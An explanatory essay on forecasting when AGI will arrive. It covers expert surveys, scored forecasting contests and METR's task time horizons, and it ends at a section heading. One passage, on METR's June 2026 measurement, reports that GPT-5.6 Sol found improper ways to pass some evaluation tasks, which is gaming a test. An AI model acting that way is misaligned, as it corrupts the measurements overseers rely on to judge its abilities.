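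Some indirect evidence suggests that public predictions are biased towards early dates. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Muehlhauser suspects that the record from the 1960s is similarly biased, because researchers with modest expectations had less reason to write them down. Nobody seems to have measured the corresponding bias among critics.

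A motive changes how much a statement is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Suppose someone thinks an advance has a 30% chance of happening within two years, and then hears a chief executive promise it. If the executive would make that promise 90% of the time when the advance is coming and 80% of the time when it is not, the promise multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which raises the probability from 30% to about 33%. A critic who would write "AI is overhyped" almost regardless of the facts should shift opinion just as little in the other direction. But a motive to make a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. The listener should rely on evidence that does not depend on the speaker, such as tests, products and the reasons given.

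### Why almost every settled forecast of AGI has failed

Until somebody builds AGI, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed must be wrong, and any forecast that may prove correct has a date still in the future. If AGI arrives in 2040, a historian writing in 2039 will find only failed predictions going back to the 1950s, and so will a historian in a world where AGI never arrives. The failure of all past predictions, which sceptics often cite, therefore hardly helps to distinguish between the two worlds. Stories about aeroplanes and reactors are biased in the opposite direction, because people choose them from among the technologies that worked, so the doubters in them are always wrong.

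The failed predictions are evidence against particular methods of forecasting. Simon and Minsky knew the programs of their day as well as anyone, but their confidence was a poor guide to what would happen. Someone who now forecasts AGI from a general impression of recent progress is using much the same method, and needs a reason to expect a better result.

Forecasts of smaller steps are more informative than forecasts of AGI itself, because they can come true or fail long before AGI exists. AI succeeded at chess, theorem proving and writing code later than optimists had predicted, and after some critics had dismissed the possibility. But these three examples were picked for their fame, so they don't show the typical delay. Estimating it would take a list of forecasts written down before anyone knew the results, including the forgotten ones, with a probability for each.

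## What surveys of experts predict

Surveys can collect predictions from people who would never have published one, and record them before anyone knows the outcome. Several teams have surveyed AI experts since 2009. The results usually reach the public as a single year, such as 2047, but that year depends a good deal on how the team words the question, whom it asks and how it combines the answers.

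### How many answers become one date

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance of HLMI by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to the three points, which gives that person's probability for every year. Then they average the curves:

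F(t) = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here N is the number of respondents and Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that HLMI will be feasible by year t. The headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

In the October 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, about four years later, and a 50% chance by 2047. Newspapers that quoted the researchers as expecting HLMI in 2047 were citing the 50% date.

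A median can also hide disagreement. Suppose half of a panel is certain that AGI will arrive in the 2030s, and the other half is certain that it will arrive in the 2090s. The average curve reaches 50% at the end of 2039 and stays flat for fifty years. If one expert changed sides, the median would become either 2039 or 2090, depending on which side they joined. Real opinions are less extreme, but experts can still be far apart. Sarma and colleagues report that when LEAP asked its experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

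Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot properly represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI is impossible. When respondents wrote "never", Grace's team entered 100 million years. Müller and Bostrom included a box for "never" in their survey of 2012 and 2013, and reported both medians and means in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. In one group, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 and the mean was 2097, because an answer can lie thousands of years in the future but not in the past.

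### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace's team invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. The results in the table come from the team, and the response rates for 2016 and 2022 come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander (June 2023).

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines could do every occupation |
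|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for HLMI moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this does not seem to explain the change, because respondents from the original two held similar opinions to the rest.

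Experts' views on narrower tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. This is odd if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means being able to do all the tasks. Perhaps answers to the general question reflect the mood of the field more than answers to the specific ones do.

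A fourth survey took place in 2024. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that its results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had still not listed them on its blog in May 2026, so the latest published answers in the series are three years old. They are useful for studying how experts forecast, but not as a guide to what AI researchers think now.

### Every task or every occupation

For the last column of the table, some respondents were asked about human-level AI in a second way. They estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, they were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in 2023 it was 69 years later, and the gap was at least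 that large in 2016 and 2022.

Chance differences between the two groups are an unlikely explanation, because the team assigned questions at random and 1,714 people answered the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation harder to imagine. Some people may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to.

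A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, which implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the team gives them equal weight.

Most respondents work on much narrower problems than general intelligence, such as computer vision, and may never have thought about the question. Alexander suspects that they make up an answer on the spot, which would explain why the wording matters so much. A change between two surveys that use identical wording is more informative than either date. Both dates moved earlier in 2023, so by that standard the shift was real. But the surveys give little reason to prefer 2047 to 2035 or 2116.

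### Tasks that AI could already do

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and some of these have since happened. Alexander compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with events up to June 2023. By his count, the experts had predicted six milestones too late and six too early, and most of the others were not yet due. They had predicted that AI would be able to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, which the experts had been almost sure it would do by then.

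The 2022 survey asked about the same milestones, and its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones had happened by June 2023. All nine came earlier than respondents expected, but any milestone reached by then would have, because the earliest date they gave for any of them was 2024. However, respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. If their forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever come that early.

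AI had reached some of the nine milestones before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and the judges who graded the milestones agreed that it played well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The experts surveyed in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They also predicted that AI would sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python programs in 2025, but by Alexander's reckoning it had done both in 2021.

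Asking about a milestone that AI has already met might be called a trick question, because people naturally assume that a survey about the future asks only about things that haven't happened. Alexander therefore looked at milestones that were met after the survey closed. ChatGPT appeared about three months later, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the experts had put four to ten years away. The experts also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

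His explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. If people say "about six years" for a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, they will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the first group will look much more accurate than the second, although both used the same rule. The data partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if the experts had only been repeating the same number of years, and not at all if they had been forecasting dates and had learned nothing new.

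The 2016 result may owe something to luck, and it looks worse now than it did in 2023. Experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037, but AI systems disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in 2026. The same people had predicted milestones in language and mathematics too late and those in *Angry Birds* and laundry too early, so adjusting all their forecasts for "optimism" or "pessimism" would have made some of them worse.

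### Who answers, and whom the researchers ask

About 15% of the researchers invited to the survey replied, and they might differ from those who didn't. Grace argues that the effect is small. Her invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", most participants could claim $50, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Her team also compared the respondents with everyone it had invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A perfectly representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

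The choice of whom to invite probably matters more. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups, participants in AGI conferences gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, while a group drawn from the 100 most-cited authors in AI gave 2050 for the same question. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the AGI researchers were the most willing to respond. They made up 72 of the 170 respondents, while the most-cited authors made up 29, and the overall median was also 2040.

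Definitions also affect the result. Müller and Bostrom used the weaker definition of HLMI, which covers most professions rather than every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on Grace's first survey, notes that weaker definitions like this should lead to earlier dates than its own, other things being equal. Its respondents did give a later date, 2061 instead of 2040, but the two surveys also asked different people. If the most-cited authors are the fairer comparison, about ten of those 21 years come from the difference in who was asked, and the stricter definition accounts for at most the other eleven. This division is rough, since the surveys also took place three or four years apart and combined their answers differently.

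### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best current source is LEAP, a three-year project that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *Introducing LEAP*. Each month the institute puts new questions to leading AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as to superforecasters and members of the public. Because the same people return, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds. Grace's surveys cannot show this, since most of their respondents are new each time.

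In the survey's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees this century. The overall probability is

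P(by year t) = 0.8 × P(by year t, if it happens before 2100)

which comes to 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The even-odds year is therefore in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.

The same wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver uses to rank inventions by importance. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among panelists who answered both times, the average expected level changed over nine months as follows:

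| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This was an upward revision, as the Forecasting Research Institute says, but a modest one. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters moved the most. The level they most often considered most likely changed from the one for credit cards in 2025 to the one for electricity in 2026.

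The panel's next two waves ran until July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's reports on them give no new date for AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* instead describe what experts expect to follow if progress up to 2030 is slow or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. Someone who expects AGI early may therefore still expect much less economic change than AGI enthusiasts do.

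### A forecast of progress or a forecast of votes?

LEAP's AGI question is about what panelists will agree on, and an earlier question of this kind caused confusion. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute's white paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post by titotal, showed that the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030, not how likely that scenario was.

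The two numbers can differ a lot. Let p be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b the share who would choose it if it were not. Then

expected share = pa + (1 − p)b

If a is 90% and b is 20%, an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer 36%. An expert who assumes the same values of a and b but answers 23% must think the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%. The published figure could therefore be far from what the experts believed.

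It is also unclear which question the panelists answered. The text was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster has said that he misread it. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, so a panelist who expected less progress had no suitable option.

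The institute corrected the wording, and the white paper now describes the 23% as a share of panelists. It defended the question itself by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so it can score the forecasts only if the question is about votes, which anyone can count. It also said that its main findings rest on other evidence. titotal accepted these points as reasonable but recommended also asking people directly what they believe, which would take little effort and remove the ambiguity.

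The 2026 AGI question asks for a probability instead of a share, so it avoids part of this problem. But experts may take years to agree that a system is AGI, and some may never agree. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and a long argument afterwards could reasonably answer 2050.

### Why company researchers give earlier dates

Leading figures at AI companies expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. A month later Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

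Much of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's could come from their definitions of AGI. Legg's minimal AGI has to do what people can typically do, while LEAP's AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk job and then convince a majority of the panel. Both forecasts could be right, with the first arriving in 2027 and the second in 2045. Definitions don't explain why Hassabis's date is also earlier than the panel's, because he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which is beyond nearly all professionals. His standard is at least as high as the panel's in this respect, but his date is some twenty years earlier.

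Timing may explain part of the remaining difference. The panelists answered in the spring of 2026, and Hassabis and Legg spoke in the autumn, after several more months of fast progress. Selection probably matters too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. Company staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their views seriously. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join such a company, and staff have a financial interest in its success. Interviews with so few people can't separate these explanations.

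Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. This result does not directly contradict Hassabis and Legg, because it concerns methods rather than dates. Someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect researchers to find the missing ideas within a few years, as Legg did in December 2025. The survey is good evidence that most respondents did not think money and computing power alone would produce AGI, but it is little evidence of when they expected AGI to arrive.

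Legg's forecast has the advantage that people can score it soon. His 65% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.12 if minimal AGI exists before 2028, and 0.42 if it doesn't. Most of the panel's probability for AGI falls on dates so distant that many panelists will die before anyone can score their forecasts.

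## Forecasts that have been scored against outcomes

Short-range forecasts can be scored sooner. Since 2021, several organisers have collected probabilities for events in AI, fixed the resolution criteria in advance and later published how accurate the forecasts were. Most questions are about benchmark scores, because anyone can look them up.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Of the other two benchmarks,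 one tested whether systems could recognise what happens in videos, and the other tested whether they could classify images altered to fool them.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts with the results at the first deadline.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
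| Altered images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The last two results were within the range forecasters had considered plausible, but those for MATH and MMLU were in the far upper tail, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have covered the MMLU result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

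Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety used software without this limit, but gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026. AI reached that level in 2022. Steinhardt had been surprised by how much progress the Hypermind forecasters expected, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. He suspects that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, but no researchers had registered predictions that could confirm this.

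The MATH result also depended heavily on luck. The 50.3% score came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic.

Forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt entered his own forecasts in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters got MATH about right but missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt had warned beforehand that their MMLU median of 72.5% was too low, because he estimated that just combining two existing models would score 74.2%.

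He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but forgot that developers would train larger models on more data. He made only modest claims about his forecasting skill because he had just two forecasts to judge.

Some of the results that outsiders were forecasting had already been achieved but not yet made public. One participant did not forecast on the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasters without inside information have to predict both what AI can do and when a company will reveal it.

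### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus on AI progress, covering benchmarks, computing power, the number of research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) tested the crowd's forecasts on those questions for bias.

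Each forecast was a probability distribution, so Prieto calculated how much of the probability lay at or below the actual result:

u = F(x)

Here F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and x is the result. If a benchmark score has u = 0.9, the crowd had thought there was a 90% chance of a score no higher than that. He reversed the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. An unbiased forecaster's values of u should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a forecaster who underestimates progress will have too many near 1.

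Over all the questions, the values were consistent with an even spread, but this hid errors in opposite directions. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though by no more than chance could explain.

This could mean that AI surprises people on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind, but Prieto doubted this because some of the other indicators had little to do with AI. The questions about computing power included the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and in some cases have none of the graphics chips that AI developers rely on. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

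The crowd was not very accurate in either direction. Its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. The site uses a version of the log score in which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the possible range scores zero. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to be far too optimistic. The result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles, but for a calibrated forecaster, results would fall between those percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

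An earlier series of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias in the 34 that had resolved. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the site found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The record from before ChatGPT therefore does not show that forecasters generally underestimated AI progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest of these exercises is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked through four stages and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of them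 had resolved by mid-2025.

Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

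| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes were unlikely, but the superforecasters were much further off. If each figure counts as a single forecast, the superforecasters' average log score is 2.60 and the experts' is 1.55 (lower is better). Someone who had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.69.

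In their first answers on MATH, the superforecasters were almost certain that the best score in 2024 would be below 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt saw this as a clue to their error and thinks they had not yet noticed the new result. At least one participant later cited his contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters raised their forecasts, but these were still too low.

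The participants underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The forecasts were even further off for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

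Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

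The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on the AI benchmarks, so these results don't show that a formula forecasts AI better than people do.

The tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn whose views of the distant future deserve more trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The test was not very sensitive. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and scores based on only 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero. There is also little reason to expect someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen to have better judgement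 about human extinction. Neither optimists nor pessimists about AI can use this result to claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A later survey collected forecasts from people who expected fast progress. Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest gathered predictions for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and X posts. The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and Lifland's AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

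While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised some of the starting scores. Where the difference was large, the table shows the starting scores from before and after the announcement.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
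| SWE-bench Verified: programming problems | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: computer security problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

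The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath almost matched the actual scores, though the FrontierMath match is partly a coincidence. Its median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the combined median fell close to the eventual score. The RE-Bench result is approximate because it comes from five of the benchmark's seven problems, and stronger models than the one tested may have existed.

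Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons given by a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some respondents judged the problems too hard for AI instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest their models were dangerous.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high. Respondents had plausibly argued that developers would train their models specifically for this benchmark. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems lowered the score, because it estimates an error rate of 5% to 10%, but OpenAI's later audit found material flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems (16%). A model that had not memorised the answers may therefore have had little chance of scoring much above 84%.

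Combined revenue was the most surprising result. It was almost twice the median forecast, even though these respondents expected faster progress than most people did. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the correct total at the end of that year was $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of about 3.4, which would have brought the correct total to about $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

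The same people overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Prieto had found in 2023 that benchmarks were ahead of expectations and other indicators were behind. That pattern held for public attention but not for money.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The median forecasts therefore have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons forecast, because respondents doubted that models could give useful help to people with only basic training.

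About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, but on revenue only 58% did. These respondents judged their uncertainty much better for benchmark scores, for which they had plenty of past data, than for revenue.

Expecting AGI soon made little difference to accuracy. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others and were slightly less accurate overall, but chance could easily explain the gap in accuracy.

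### The expert panel's forecasts about coding

Two recent forecasts by the LEAP panel were less successful. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, because there were only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had together solved three, but none had solved more than one.

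The other forecast concerned the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this as a **time horizon**. It has skilled people do each task, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

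where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half. Setting it to 80% instead gives

t₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

If β is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model works on it. A model often finishes several times faster than a person.

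When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That already exceeded the public's median forecast but not the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

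These forecasts will very probably prove too low. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports continued fast progress on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that some of these abilities are still improving exponentially.

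However, it has become hard to say by how much forecasters were wrong, because the tests have too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. In the set of 228 tasks that METR used until the autumn, only five take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. Cheating by the models makes the problem worse. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found improper ways to pass some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three measurements robust.

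### Extending the trend

Since individuals in the 2022 tournament could not beat a rule that extended the current trend, it is worth asking how that rule would have done on time horizons. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

There are 8.4 months between 20 April and the end of 2026. Over that period, 1.5 hours grows to 3.4 hours if the doubling time is seven months, which matches the median expert's forecast, and to 6.4 hours if it is four months. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes the rate from 2019 to 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year, which is close to a seven-month doubling time. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart. Both forecasts extend a trend, and the difference depends on which years one treats as typical.

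In January 2026 Cotra, who had finished third in the AI Digest survey, forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. Because progress seemed to have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. Her adjustment to the trend was in the right direction but far too small, and by March she guessed in Planned Obsolescence that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

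In other cases, the evidence on extending trends is mixed. Forecasters would have done better on Cybench if more of them had extended the existing trend. Many respondents did extend the revenue trend, assuming growth of two to three times a year, and their forecasts were much too low. On MATH in 2021 there was hardly any trend to extend, since the benchmark was new and the best score was 6.9%.

A trend also depends on the scale of measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain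 part of the rapid growth in earlier years. If so, the continued growth since then is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that factor equals about five months of progress, which matters little for a long-range forecast but a lot for one that resolves at the end of the year.

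### How far the errors generalise

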